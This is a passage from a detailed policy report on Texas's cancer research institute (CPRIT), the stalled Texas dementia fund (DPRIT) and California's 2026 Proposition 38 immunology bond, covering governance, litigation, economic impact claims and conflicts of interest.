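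Lawmakers dealt with matching funds partly by relaxing the rule. Federal research grants include a percentage for overhead, such as buildings and administration, while CPRIT pays no more than 5 percent. Senate Bill 149 lets a university count the difference as its own contribution. A university with a federal overhead rate of 55 percent could count 50 percent of a grant's value, which would meet the whole requirement without new money. The change made the rule easier to enforce but reduced the amount of additional research it was likely to bring in.

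Texas lawmakers replaced CPRIT's entire committee less than a year after the Peloton disclosure, whereas CIRM's board had kept its structure through two critical reviews. The lawmakers could do this because voters had left the rules for managing CPRIT to be set by statute. The same power would have let a less sympathetic legislature withhold CPRIT's funding or fill the agency with political allies.

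Senate Bill 149 did not reduce that political control. Unlike CIRM's board members, members of the new committee serve "at the pleasure" of the leader who appointed them and can be removed at any time. Smith (2013), in the Austin Chronicle column *Then There's This*, argued that Perry remained in charge of CPRIT after the reforms. This was an exaggeration, because Perry appointed only a third of the committee, but the law still relied heavily on the good faith of three politicians.

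Reforming CPRIT took most of 2013. In July it withdrew all pending applications from companies and invited them to reapply under the new rules without another fee, according to Xconomy's *Texas Cancer Agency Withdraws Pending Startup Funding Applications* (2013). State leaders lifted the freeze in the fall, after about ten months, and CPRIT resumed its grants. The new committee began setting yearly priorities for each grant program in 2014, as CPRIT's *2013 Annual Report* explains. The law had not required yearly priorities before the reform.

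### The trial of Jerald Cobbs

A Travis County grand jury indicted Cobbs in December 2013 over the Peloton grant. The charge, securing the execution of a document by deception, carried five years to life in prison. Prosecutors alleged that Cobbs had deceived Gimson and CPRIT's general counsel by not telling them that the application had skipped review. They considered no charges against Peloton, according to BioCentury's *Cancer Prevention & Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) cancer news*. The grand jury also heard evidence about two other awards but charged nobody over them.

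Cobbs pleaded not guilty, and his trial began in August 2015. According to the Texas Tribune (2015), assistant district attorney Rob Drummond told the jury that Texas had paid Cobbs $175,000 a year to make sure grants went through proper review. Drummond argued that Cobbs had instead worked to deceive his superiors into signing an $11 million contract.

The jury acquitted Cobbs on August 25 because it was not persuaded that he had deliberately misled his colleagues, according to the Texas Tribune (2015). Prosecutors charged no other state official in the investigation, as the Associated Press' *Former CPRIT Executive Not Guilty Of Criminal Charges* noted, so the scandal ended without a conviction.

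The verdict did not change the auditors' finding that nobody had reviewed Peloton's application. A missing review is not a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to prove that Cobbs meant to deceive people by keeping quiet about it. The affidavit rule makes such a case simpler, because a chief executive who recommends an unreviewed project must now either lie under oath or admit in writing that the review is missing.

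## What the Texas cancer institute achieved and its 2019 renewal

In January 2013 Texas lawmakers published draft budgets with no money for CPRIT. Less than seven years later they asked voters to double its funding, and 64 percent agreed. By then CPRIT had helped bring to Texas a scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, and the drug company Merck had agreed to buy a company CPRIT had funded for up to $2.2 billion. CPRIT played a limited part in both successes.

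### Where the money went

CPRIT had awarded $4.1 billion in 2,285 grants by the spring of 2026, according to CPRIT's *Quarterly Snapshot* (2026). CPRIT's 2025 annual report counts 149 recipients by August 2025, including universities, community organizations and companies. Three researchers at Rice University, Evans, Matthews and Russell (2025), in *A Texas-Sized, Texas-Shaped Approach to Biomedical Research*, broke down the awards made by 2024:

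| Purpose | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research (studies with patients) | $1.1 billion | 30% |
| Recruiting scientists | $961 million | 26% |
| Translational research (turning discoveries into possible treatments) | $757 million | 21% |
| Basic research | $397 million | 11% |
| Prevention | $381 million | 10% |
| Research training | $90 million | 2% |

Grants to companies fall within the research categories. State law limits prevention to a tenth of the money.

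In 2018 the National Cancer Institute awarded $249 million for research in Texas, and CPRIT roughly doubled that, according to *Who's afraid of big government?*, a Research!America column from just before the 2019 vote. CPRIT also counts 72,559 patients in 452 clinical trials or studies. The 452 include more than tests of new treatments, so the figure is not comparable with CIRM's 119 trials.

### Recruiting scientists

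By May 2026, CPRIT's grants had helped Texas institutions recruit 351 scientists, according to CPRIT's *Real Momentum Measurable Results* (2026). The average cost was a little under $3 million per scientist. Two cancer researchers will join the University of Texas at Austin in January 2027 with grants from an August round worth more than $35 million, according to UT News' *2 New Cancer Researchers Join UT Faculty, Thanks to CPRIT Grants* (2026).

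The best-known recruit is James Allison. In 2011 a $10 million CPRIT grant helped M.D. Anderson hire him from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, and he moved to Texas in 2012. In 2018 he shared the Nobel Prize in medicine with the Japanese scientist Tasuku Honjo.

Allison had studied CTLA-4, a protein that acts as a brake on the immune system's T cells. In the 1990s, at the University of California, Berkeley, he and his colleagues showed that mice could fight off tumors if an antibody blocked this protein. The first drug to work this way, ipilimumab, won FDA approval in March 2011. Texas therefore paid for Allison's later work and his ability to attract other scientists to Houston, not for the discovery that earned the prize. The value of those contributions is harder to measure.

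Evans and colleagues report that some other prominent recruits stayed briefly, spent the CPRIT money and then retired or left the state. CPRIT responded by capping recruitment grants at $6 million and giving priority to early- and mid-career scientists. Allison's grant would exceed this cap.

Part of Texas's gain was also a loss to other states. More than half of the 181 scientists recruited by 2019 came from California, Massachusetts and New York. Most of them would presumably have continued their research there, so recruiting them helped cancer patients in general less than it helped Texas universities. Still, the newcomers strengthened institutions that had been behind. Before CPRIT, M.D. Anderson was the only center in Texas with the National Cancer Institute's highest designation, and now three centers have it.

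### Screening and prevention

CPRIT had awarded $434 million to 332 prevention projects by May 2026, and these had reached all 254 Texas counties. It credits them with 11.8 million "prevention services", but most of these were not medical:

- 4.47 million were education or training.
- 2.96 million were navigation, which means helping people find and obtain care.
- 4.39 million were clinical services, such as screenings, vaccinations and genetic tests.

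The projects detected 58,507 cancers and precursors. A precursor is an abnormality, such as a colon polyp, that may or may not turn into cancer. Far fewer people learned they had cancer. The 2019 column, which counted only cancers, gave a total of just over 3,600.

Neither count measures how many lives the program saved, because doctors would have found some of these cancers anyway. But Texas has the highest share of uninsured residents in the country, and CPRIT's projects serve many people with poor access to care. Many of them would probably have gone without screening otherwise.

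Researchers could test this by comparing cancer deaths in counties that received projects early with deaths in counties that received them later. A CPRIT grantee has assessed the prevention awards of 2010 to 2020 to identify best practices and guide the program, according to CPRIT's *Fiscal Year 2026 Program Priorities*. That assessment can help CPRIT choose better projects, but it does not establish whether fewer Texans died of cancer.

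### Companies and the Peloton drug

CPRIT has invested $859.9 million in 79 companies, which have raised $8.14 billion from other sources, or about $9 for every dollar from the state. Its academic grantees have raised another $4.31 billion. Some of this money would probably have come without CPRIT's funding, as with the outside money that CIRM counts.

Peloton Therapeutics is the most successful of the companies and the most awkward for CPRIT, which awarded it $11 million in 2010 without any review. Scientists from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center founded the company to develop drugs against HIF-2α, a protein that helps cells cope with low oxygen. In most kidney cancers, a faulty gene lets this protein build up, and the tumor grows new blood vessels as if it were short of oxygen. Peloton's drug blocks the protein.

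Peloton raised $150 million from investors in February 2019 and was about to go public when Merck announced on May 21 that it would buy the company. Merck agreed to pay $1.05 billion upfront and up to $1.15 billion more if the drug met approval and sales targets, according to D Magazine's *Merck’s $2 Billion Acquisition of Dallas-based Peloton Therapeutics* (2019). The FDA approved the drug, belzutifan (sold as Welireg), in August 2021 for tumors in people with von Hippel-Lindau disease, a rare inherited condition. In December 2023 the agency extended the approval to advanced kidney cancer that had resisted other treatments.

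Private investors paid for most of this. They put $304 million of venture capital into Peloton and recovered about 3.5 times that amount from the first payment alone, according to Scrip's *Merck Buys Peloton On Eve Of IPO, Expands Kidney Cancer Portfolio*. CPRIT's award was less than 4 percent of their investment, but it came at the start, when a new company usually has the most trouble raising money.

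The drug's success does not show that CPRIT was right to skip the review. A funder has to choose its procedure before it knows which projects will work, so the fair test is how a procedure performs across many grants. CPRIT bypassed its reviewers on three large awards. One led to the drug, one paid for a clinical trials network that collapsed, and CPRIT withdrew the third. Three awards are far too few to show that unreviewed projects do better than reviewed ones.

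There is also little reason to think reviewers would have turned Peloton down. Its founders were established scientists, and investors later examined the company closely before putting in hundreds of millions of dollars. A review in 2010 would probably have delayed Peloton by a few months. Skipping the review led CPRIT to suspend the company's payments in 2012 and contributed to a ten-month freeze on grants to everyone else.

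### The economic impact reports

CPRIT's largest claims concern the Texas economy, and they come from the Perryman Group, a consulting firm in Waco. CPRIT pays the firm for a yearly assessment; CPRIT (2024) listed the contract among those its committee would be asked to renew. The reports contain two very different sets of figures. These are the results for 2024 from The Perryman Group's *An Economic Assessment of the Cost of Cancer in Texas* (2024):

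| Yearly effect | CPRIT's spending and its ripple effects | With "downstream" benefits added |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $672 million | $27.1 billion |
| Jobs | 7,638 | 224,575 |
| State and local taxes | $53 million | $2.1 billion |

The first column comes from an input-output model like the one Wei and Rose used for CIRM, and it has the same weakness. The tax figure equals about a fifth of CPRIT's yearly spending, about the same share as in California.

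Downstream benefits are the later results of research and screening, such as better health, new companies and the outside grants that recruited scientists bring with them. Research accounts for about 96 percent of the $27.1 billion. The Perryman Group says in its appendices that it estimated these benefits partly from typical returns on medical research elsewhere, because most of CPRIT's own results are still to come. It then compounded the benefits from year to year.

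Because this method relies on average returns, it would have produced an estimate close to the average even if CPRIT had chosen its projects badly. Perryman included actual results where it could, such as the number of scientists recruited, but these do not show how many illnesses the research prevented.

The screening estimates have a similar problem. Perryman calculated that each dollar CPRIT spends on prevention saves $2.19 in health care costs, using returns that it called "unlikely to be specific to Texas". The estimate is optimistic, because most cancer screening improves health but costs more than it saves.

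The report also states that every dollar CPRIT invests returns $98.53 in output. With output of $27.1 billion, that ratio implies spending of about $275 million, which is close to CPRIT's budget for a single year. But the $27.1 billion includes benefits from all the research since 2010. Dividing 15 years of benefits by one year of spending makes the return look many times larger than it is, even if every other assumption is correct.

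Two comparisons suggest that the total of $27.1 billion a year is too high. It is about 1 percent of the Texas economy. It also equals Perryman's estimate of what Texas would gain by 2054 if it cut its cancer rate to the average of the five states with the lowest rates. CPRIT would therefore already be producing as much as that large improvement in public health.

Perryman tried to allow for other ways Texas could have used the money, but this only lowered its estimate of the state taxes CPRIT has generated since its creation from $22.6 billion to $22.1 billion. In effect, the firm assumed that almost none of those other uses would have had lasting benefits.

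The headline figures keep growing. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *What is the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT)?* puts output for fiscal year 2025 at an estimated $32.74 billion. But the narrower measure was higher in 2015, when The Perryman Group's *An Economic Assessment of the Cost of Cancer in Texas* (2015) put it at $762.4 million, than in 2024. The growth therefore comes from the downstream estimates, and partly from newer studies that report higher rates of return.

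CPRIT mixes the two kinds of figures on its May 2026 fact sheet. It claims $1.38 billion in total expenditures for 2025, which matches the narrower calculation, and $2.57 billion in yearly tax receipts, which matches the broader one. Together, these figures would mean that governments collected more in tax than the total amount spent. Before the 2019 vote, CPRIT used the narrower tax figure of $58 million.

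### The 2019 renewal

These reports nevertheless helped CPRIT politically. Evans and colleagues describe how CPRIT talked less about cures and more about jobs and investment after the scandal. They argue that this made CPRIT look like a public good instead of a favor to well-connected universities. Lawmakers also had more direct reasons to trust it. They had written the new rules, the leaders of the two chambers appointed six of the nine members of the oversight committee, and CPRIT had a new chief executive and a compliance officer who could block improper awards.

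By the fall of 2019 CPRIT had awarded more than $2.4 billion of its original $3 billion. It could not support itself at the same scale, because it was spending up to $300 million a year and its grants had brought Texas just under $4 million in royalties in about ten years. Peloton's investors had made large profits from its sale, but its drug was not yet on the market.

The 2007 debate over borrowing also returned. Some critics wanted to fund CPRIT from the regular budget to avoid interest, while supporters of the bonds warned that a recession or political change could interrupt the money. The supporters' argument was weaker in Texas than in California, because Texas lawmakers have to appropriate CPRIT's bond money every two years anyway. Borrowing mainly meant they didn't have to find $300 million in current revenue each time.

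Other critics thought the state could help more people, especially children, by spending the money elsewhere. Vivian Ho, a health economist at Rice, had opposed the 2007 measure because she thought the sum was too small to matter and expected the federal government to pay for cancer research. By 2019 she had changed her mind, citing the strength of M.D. Anderson and UT Southwestern. She also doubted lawmakers would spend the money on better things, since they had refused to expand Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Ho's argument would carry less weight in a state with a more generous legislature.

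Lawmakers overwhelmingly agreed to put the renewal on the ballot as Proposition 6, and voters approved it on November 5, 2019. Grens reports in *Texas Taxpayers to Give Cancer Research Another $3 Billion* that CPRIT would receive $300 million a year for another ten years.

Support for CPRIT had risen three percentage points since 2007, whereas support for CIRM in California fell eight points between its two votes. Texas had some advantages unrelated to how well CPRIT was run. Cancer research is uncontroversial, and almost every family has some experience of the disease. Texans also tend to approve constitutional amendments, and they passed nine of the ten on the ballot that day. Still, the result shows that such a program can survive a grant scandal if lawmakers fix its problems quickly.

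### Funding now and proposals for change

In the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, the state sold $298.1 million of bonds for CPRIT, just under the legal limit of $300 million, according to CPRIT's *Financial Statements* (2025). CPRIT paid out $279.7 million in grants and spent $21.2 million on operations. The legislature granted the full $300 million again for 2026. CPRIT has already awarded $4.1 billion of its $6 billion and needs some of the rest for running costs, so the money will probably last until about 2031 or 2032. CPRIT will then need another constitutional amendment to keep borrowing.

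Some lawmakers want the state to get more of its money back. The law requires CPRIT to balance the state's share of royalties against the need not to hinder research, according to Texas Public Law's *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 102.256*. In 2025 State Senator Bryan Hughes introduced a bill to make a "reasonable return on investment" one of CPRIT's official purposes. Hughes's *S.B. No. 2796* set a nonbinding target of at least 1 percent a year and required CPRIT to hire a chief investment officer. It also favored projects likely to reach the market within 15 years and repay the state within 20. The Legislative Budget Board reported that CPRIT expected the changes to cost about $1.5 million a year.

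The 15-year preference would have helped Peloton, whose drug took 11 years, and hurt basic research and most prevention work, which rarely produce anything to sell. Even Allison's discovery took about 15 years to become a drug. CPRIT's accounts from December 2025 still list its three older purposes, which do not include a financial return.

Another proposal that year, a lawmaker's budget amendment on the Texas Legislature's website, would have transferred any CPRIT bond proceeds left over in August 2025 to public schools so that the state could reduce local property taxes. According to the amendment, the likely balance was zero. The transfer would probably have conflicted with the state constitution, which reserves the bond proceeds for CPRIT's work.

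## The Texas dementia institute: approved by voters, stopped by a lawsuit

In 2025 Texas lawmakers tried to do for dementia what CPRIT had done for cancer. The state had a surplus, so this time it did not need to borrow. Voters agreed by more than two to one to move $3 billion into a fund for the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT). A year later the money was still unspent because of a lawsuit about voting machines, as Langford reported in *Texas' $3B dementia fund languishes in court a year later* (2026).

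### A copy of CPRIT, paid for in cash

Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, made DPRIT a priority, and most lawmakers of both parties supported it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas poised to ask voters to approve $3 billion to study dementia* (2025). Senator Joan Huffman, a Houston Republican, sponsored a constitutional amendment to fund the institute and a bill to create it. In the House, 119 of the 150 members co-authored that chamber's version of the bill, according to the Texas Medical Center's *Dementia Prevention Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT)*.

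Texas lawmakers need two-thirds of each chamber, or 100 House votes and 21 Senate votes, to put an amendment on the ballot, according to Texas Impact's *Getting Ready for the 2025 Constitutional Election*. The House passed the DPRIT amendment 123 to 21 in April, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 30 to 0 in May.

The bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 5*, repeats most of the rules that lawmakers wrote for CPRIT after its grant scandal. Under these rules, the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint the members of an oversight committee and can dismiss them. Nobody can join the committee if they or their spouse work for an institution that receives DPRIT money. The institute will close in September 2035 unless lawmakers renew it.

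DPRIT differs from CPRIT mainly in where its money comes from. Under the amendment, the Texas Legislature's *S.J.R. No. 3*, the state comptroller was to move $3 billion from general revenue into a dedicated fund on January 1, 2026. DPRIT can use the fund only for research and prevention programs on dementia, Parkinson's disease and related disorders, for buildings, and for its running costs. Lawmakers would need another statewide vote to spend the money on anything else.

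However, DPRIT can't spend the money until the legislature releases it. The legislature may appropriate up to $300 million a year from the fund, the same amount CPRIT can borrow, but it doesn't have to appropriate any. A hostile legislature could leave the fund untouched and the institute without a budget, so the constitution protects DPRIT's savings better than its yearly income.

DPRIT spends its fund's original sum, which would last ten years at the maximum rate, and the interest goes to the state's general revenue. The Lamb County Leader-News' *Senate approves Dementia Research Institute Bill* loosely called the fund an endowment, which normally means a fund that spends its investment earnings and keeps the original sum.

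### The vote and the election contest

Texans approved all 17 constitutional amendments on the November 4, 2025 ballot. The DPRIT amendment was Proposition 14, the same number as California's 2020 stem cell renewal. The unofficial count was 2,016,281 to 924,001, or 68.6 percent in favor.

Nine days later three voters filed an election contest, a lawsuit that asks a court to overturn an election result. Huggins, Kuslich and Silvester (2025), in *Contestants' Petition Asserting an Election Contest*, represented themselves without a lawyer. Their argument ran as follows:

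1. Texas may use only voting machines that meet federal standards, and a laboratory accredited by the US Election Assistance Commission must test them.
2. The laboratories that tested the state's machines did not have valid accreditation.
3. Every vote that passed through those machines was therefore illegal. Only two small counties, Collingsworth and Kent, had counted paper ballots by hand, and they supplied 408 of the 2.9 million votes.
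4. The illegal votes far outnumbered the margin of victory, so nobody could know the true result and the state had to hold a new election.

This argument did not require evidence that any machine had miscounted a vote. The Texas Secretary of State's office, which tests and approves the machines, says they were properly certified. If the three voters were right, the other 16 amendments would also be invalid, since Texans had voted on them with the same machines, but the three contested only Proposition 14. In their petition, they complained that a "$3 billion diversion of general revenue" had harmed them as taxpayers.

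Legal experts and lawmakers thought the real issue was money. They said people who bring such cases are typically conservatives who oppose new spending, according to a Texas Tribune report on MyParisTexas, a local news site. That may be true of the three plaintiffs, though two of them, Shannon Huggins and Lars Kuslich, had also challenged voting machines in earlier elections.

### Why a weak case could stop the fund

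The election contest stopped DPRIT without any ruling from a judge. The Texas Tribune reported that, under Texas law at the time, a constitutional amendment could not take effect while someone was contesting its election in court. Governor Greg Abbott said he would not certify the result until the case was over. Anyone who filed a contest could therefore delay an amendment until the courts resolved the case.

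State leaders already knew about this problem. In 2023, activists used similar claims about voting machines to contest every amendment on the ballot. Those amendments took effect only because the activists failed to deliver their papers properly to the Secretary of State, which left Abbott free to certify the results.

The Senate passed a remedy three times in 2025, as Patrick recounted in *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick Statement on DPRIT Lawsuit* (2025). The first bill died in the House. Lawmakers then added its provisions to a larger bill on the courts, which Abbott vetoed for unrelated reasons. The third bill, House Bill 16, passed in a special session in September, and Abbott signed it. The law lets an amendment take effect even if someone contests the election.

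But new Texas laws normally can't take effect until about 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to start them sooner. House Bill 16 took effect too late to help DPRIT, on December 4, 2025, a month after the election and three weeks after the contest began.

### The case in court

It briefly looked as if DPRIT might escape the same way the 2023 amendments had. At the first hearing, on December 2, Judge Maya Guerra Gamble established in 21 minutes that the plaintiffs had not properly served Abbott or the comptroller. She refused to consider an injunction that day, but the case continued and DPRIT remained delayed.

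On February 4, 2026, another Travis County judge, Jan Soifer, heard two hours of argument about whether the voters were entitled to bring the case. She agreed with the state that they were not. She also refused to block Abbott from certifying the result, Langford reported. By then only Huggins and Jose Silvester remained as plaintiffs. Their right to appeal kept DPRIT on hold, and they filed an appeal.

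The appeal went to the 15th Court of Appeals, which handles cases involving the state government. In September the Alzheimer's Association and the American Heart Association asked the court to uphold Soifer's decision. They argued that further delay was against the public interest, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Organizations Unite to Defend Texas Dementia Research Initiative* (2026).

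The state has some reason for confidence. In November 2024 the same court reversed a trial court's decision in favor of three Bexar County voters, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' mandate in *Jane Nelson v. Travis Eubanks* (2025). This appears to be the dispute over a 2023 amendment that the Texas Civil Justice League describes in a summary of a ruling by Justice April Farris. But Farris rejected the state's argument that the voters' mistakes in delivering their papers had made the case moot. If the court takes the same view of DPRIT, the errors Gamble found will not be enough to end the case, and the state will have to win on Soifer's reasoning.

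Lawsuits also delayed California's stem cell agency, CIRM, but it legally existed from the start and could make grants with borrowed money. DPRIT's amendment is not yet in effect, so the institute has no fund to borrow against.

### November 2026: a new government and a new repeal effort

By June 2026 the comptroller's office had set aside the $3 billion and said it would stay unspent until the courts decided the case, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas' big health priorities* (2026). The money was still unspent in November, when the politics around the fund changed completely.

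Patrick, Abbott and every other Republican running for statewide office lost on November 3, as Klibanoff reported in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (2026). Democrats also won the House, but Republicans kept the Senate, according to Evans (2026) in *Texas election results*. The Associated Press account by Vertuno, Wilder and Bedayn (2026), *Democrats deliver a stunning rout in Texas to retake power*, also reports that Democrats won the governorship and the House. The summary of Langford's November article is therefore only half right when it refers to a "Democrat-controlled Legislature".

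If the courts release the money after the new officials take office in January 2027, Patrick will have no control over the institute he promoted. Democrats will hold two of the three offices that appoint its oversight committee, and probably the third as well, since House members elect the speaker. They have no obvious reason to abandon DPRIT, which many of them voted for. In June, House Democrat John Bucy of Austin called the delay unfortunate and blamed Republicans for encouraging the election conspiracy theories that were holding up one of their own priorities.

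The fund also faces a new repeal attempt, according to KRGV's *A $3 billion dementia fund languishes a year after Texas voters approved* (2026). This is apparently House Bill 822, from Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican who had already tried to abolish DPRIT in 2025. His earlier bill (Texas Legislature, 2025) would have given the money to the Texas Education Agency to reduce local school property taxes. It depended on a second constitutional amendment, which would have appeared on the same ballot as the proposal to create DPRIT but never reached voters.

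Once DPRIT's amendment takes effect, a full repeal will again need two-thirds of each chamber and a statewide vote. In a House with a Democratic majority, at least 26 Democrats would have to support repeal, which is unlikely for a program that passed with 123 votes. Until the amendment takes effect, the money is less secure because the clause that reserves it for dementia is not in force. It is unclear whether the comptroller's decision to set the money aside would stop the next legislature from spending it on something else.

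The amendment's date for the transfer has already passed, and the clause ordering the transfer expires on January 1, 2029. If the case lasts that long, Texas could have a constitutional duty to run the institute but no instruction to fund it.

### The argument over protected spending

Texas Policy Research, a group that favors smaller government, opposed Proposition 14 because it "commits billions of taxpayer dollars outside the normal appropriations process" (*Dementia Prevention Proposition Still on Hold After Court Ruling*). The group argued that writing a permanent institute into the constitution would give lawmakers less oversight and less freedom to respond to future needs. Harrison's bills reflect a similar view of priorities, that the state should return surplus money to taxpayers.

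The criticism is partly overstated, because DPRIT cannot spend anything without an ordinary appropriation, and the leaders who appoint its committee can dismiss it. But the criticism is right about the original $3 billion. Texas limits how fast spending from state taxes can grow, and the amendment exempts the transfer from that limit, so lawmakers could set aside the money without cutting anything else. Texas Policy Research's *89th Legislature SJR 3* also points out that the amendment provides no income to refill the fund.

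The group's broader argument is weaker. Texas Policy Research's *Texas' Dementia Prevention and Research Institute* describes CPRIT as a failure that DPRIT would repeat, but DPRIT starts with the rules that lawmakers tightened after CPRIT's scandal.

Supporters mostly answered by pointing to the scale of the disease. About 460,000 Texans over 65 have Alzheimer's, and the state expects its population over 65 to double within 25 years. They also called CPRIT a proven model and hoped DPRIT would attract leading scientists and new companies. In *Moonshot Funding for Dementia* (Watson, 2026), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin said DPRIT could help replace lost federal grants. One of them, the psychologist Audrey Duarte, was considering a proposal to predict which Texans are most likely to suffer cognitive decline.

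These are good reasons to fund dementia research, but they don't explain why the constitution should protect the money. The best argument for protecting it is the one CPRIT's supporters made in 2007, that top researchers will not move to Texas for a program that might vanish in the next budget. DPRIT only partly addresses this concern, since lawmakers still decide every two years how much it can spend.

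### What cash saves and what it risks

The main advantage of cash is that the state pays no interest. *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (McGinty, 2025) places the amendment's entire cost in the 2026 fiscal year, including $191,689 to publish it, and shows no cost in the next four years. When Texas chose to borrow $3 billion for CPRIT in 2007, it expected to pay about $1.6 billion in interest.

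The state earns money on the fund while it waits. If the fund earned 4 percent and DPRIT spent $300 million at the end of each year, general revenue would receive about $660 million over ten years. DPRIT would get none of this, so inflation would steadily reduce what its grants could buy. At 2.5 percent inflation, a year's delay would reduce the fund's purchasing power by about $75 million.

A program funded with cash also doesn't depend on the bond market, which twice left CIRM short of money. Now that House Bill 16 is in force, a new Texas fund like DPRIT's could start work while opponents were still contesting the vote. But a program funded with bonds might still have to wait until investors felt safe buying them.

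But a state can only do this when it has $3 billion to spare, and DPRIT will need another surplus, or a different source of money, when the fund runs out. Taxpayers also give up the whole sum at once, long before researchers can use most of it.

A large balance also tempts politicians to redirect it. Harrison could offer voters $3 billion in property tax relief, whereas opponents of an unsold bond can offer only lower future debt. CPRIT borrows roughly what it needs each year, so it never has much for lawmakers to take.

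## California's 2026 immunology bond and the donor who wrote it

While the Texas dementia fund was held up in court, California voters approved the largest research bond in either state so far. Proposition 38 authorizes $8.4 billion for immunology, the study of how the body defends itself against disease, and for immunotherapy, which uses those defenses as treatment. Gary Michelson, a billionaire surgeon and inventor, wrote the measure. Half the money will go to a single research institute, and the only one known to qualify is one Michelson co-founded and chairs.

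### The conditions for the first $4.2 billion

Proposition 38 does not name the institute. It tells the State Department of Public Health to choose a nonprofit that meets a list of conditions. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway*, an investigation for the news site CalMatters that Piedmont Exedra republished, compared the list with public information about the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy in Los Angeles:

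| Condition | The California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit founded by January 1, 2025, mainly for immunology research | Nonprofit since 2022 |
| An agreement, signed by the same date, with a University of California campus whose health system has over 35,000 inpatient admissions and 3.5 million outpatient visits a year | Affiliated with UCLA, which has at least 46,000 admissions and had 4.1 million visits in 2025 |
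| Several senior campus officials on its board | Four, including UCLA's chancellor |
| A site of at least 200,000 square feet, owned or leased as of January 1, 2026 | 360,000 to 500,000 square feet planned on UCLA property |
| At least $250 million in donations or pledges | A reported $250 million |
| At least $50 million for a "rapid vaccine development program" and $50 million for a "microbiome research program" | Gifts from Michelson and his wife for two programs with nearly the same descriptions |

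The hospital condition rules out every campus except UCLA. The University of California, San Francisco, came closest, with 3.4 million outpatient visits. A UCLA spokesperson confirmed that no other nonprofit affiliated with the campus could meet the remaining conditions. The deadlines also kept out newcomers, because an institute had to have an affiliation agreement identifying the $250 million by January 1, 2025, and its site by January 1, 2026.

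Sarah Hill, a political scientist at California State University, Fullerton, told CalMatters that Proposition 38 was "very clearly designed to support a specific nonprofit". In 2024, Californians passed a similar measure, Proposition 34, with 50.9 percent of the vote. It limited how some health care providers could spend money and appeared to apply only to the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which it never named. Proposition 38, by contrast, pays the institute $4.2 billion.

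Michelson may have had a legal reason to leave out the institute's name. Article II of the California Constitution forbids ballot measures that name or identify a private corporation to perform a function. Opponents could argue that the measure's detailed conditions identify the institute as clearly as its name would. The state could reply that the department chooses the institute. If no institute both qualifies and wants the money, the department must relax the conditions just enough to find one.

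### Michelson's money and the campaign's answer

Michelson is an orthopedic surgeon, medical inventor and philanthropist, according to the Times of San Diego. He has given the institute at least $120 million since 2022, and Zinshteyn identified him as its primary funder. The state had already contributed $200 million, which helped secure the UCLA site.

He also paid to put the measure on the ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026) lists only Michelson, his Michelson Center for Public Policy and Meyer Luskin, another co-founder of the institute, as major funders of the petition. Michelson and Luskin were also the only top donors to the Yes campaign on the state's list, according to GrowSF, an advocacy group that opposed the measure.

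Two committees supporting Proposition 38 had reported $71.2 million in contributions by October 22, while opponents had reported $11,990, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The supporters' total may count some money twice if one committee passed funds to the other, but they raised at least $58.2 million, or nearly $5,000 for every dollar opponents reported. The 2020 campaign to renew CIRM also faced little opposition and raised about $15 million.

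The bond provides $4.2 billion for a research program Michelson chairs, 35 times the $120 million he is known to have given it. The institute is a nonprofit, so he cannot take its surplus as profit. He does not own it, although *California voters pass billionaire's measure to bankroll his own medical lab* (Dembosky, 2026) describes it as his.

In public, Michelson talked about patients, saying in an announcement by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2026) that the measure would keep California "at the forefront of developing cures". The association, whose members work in the field that the bond will fund, had never before endorsed a state ballot initiative.

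The campaign's spokesperson, Claudia Briggs, denied that the conditions fit only one institute and said she could not say which others might qualify. She told CalMatters that the conditions would ensure the winner had enough money and space, and close enough ties to the university, to speed up research "immediately".

This explains why the measure sets a minimum size and requires some existing funding, but not why a good immunology institute needs a program on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, or why it must have signed an agreement by January 2025. The institute also may not be ready to use its full site right away. It belongs to the UCLA Research Park, which is under construction and should be fully occupied by 2035, according to Daily Bruin's *Prop 38 passes, authorizing $8.4B bond for immunology and immunotherapy research* (2026). The measure requires only that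 the site have "an intended purpose" as a research facility.

Voters could easily have missed the connection, because as of July the campaign's website did not mention the institute as a likely recipient. CBS News' *California Prop. 38 to use bond money to fund immunology research* (2026) presented the measure as raising a broader question about private interests using the initiative process.

### A council that funds its own members

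Other researchers can compete for the second half of the money, but only if their employer has a seat on the Advisory and Accountability Research Council. The chancellors of seven University of California campuses each appoint one member. These seven members then choose 10 to 15 more from other nonprofit universities and research institutes in the state, so the seven campuses decide which of their rivals can compete with them for grants. The university's Merced, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz campuses have no seats.

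Every council member therefore represents an institution that can receive grants, compared with 18 of the 29 members of CIRM's original board. Members recuse themselves only from their own employers' applications, as CIRM's board members did at first, and all of them can vote on the priorities for every round. Unlike CIRM, which had scientists from outside California score proposals, the new council can judge applications without outside reviewers.

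The council must adopt conflict-of-interest standards based on the practices of the National Academy of Sciences, which could close some of the gaps. The measure also requires the council to fund specific projects, so members cannot divide the money into equal block grants.

The institute that receives the first half will have a good deal of influence over the second half too:

- The council must confer with the institute before making final decisions on grants.
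- Grant winners must offer the institute a substantial role in their research and offer UCLA a role in any clinical trials.
- The institute can review and comment on all deals to license or sell discoveries, and it takes the lead in negotiating them for projects it has joined.
- The institute can request bond sales, but the measure gives the council no such power.

UCLA's representative will also chair the council for the first two years. Briggs defended the university's special role by citing the size of its hospital network and the diversity of patients in Los Angeles. These are good reasons to run trials there, but they do not justify giving one institute so much influence over its competitors' grants.

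### Audits and public records

The campaign promised strict accountability and often cited a 2 percent cap on administrative costs. The cap, worth up to $168 million, applies only to the state agencies and committees that run the program, not to the institute's own administrative spending. The council's grants generally cannot include more than 20 percent for overhead, but this limit does not apply to the institute either.

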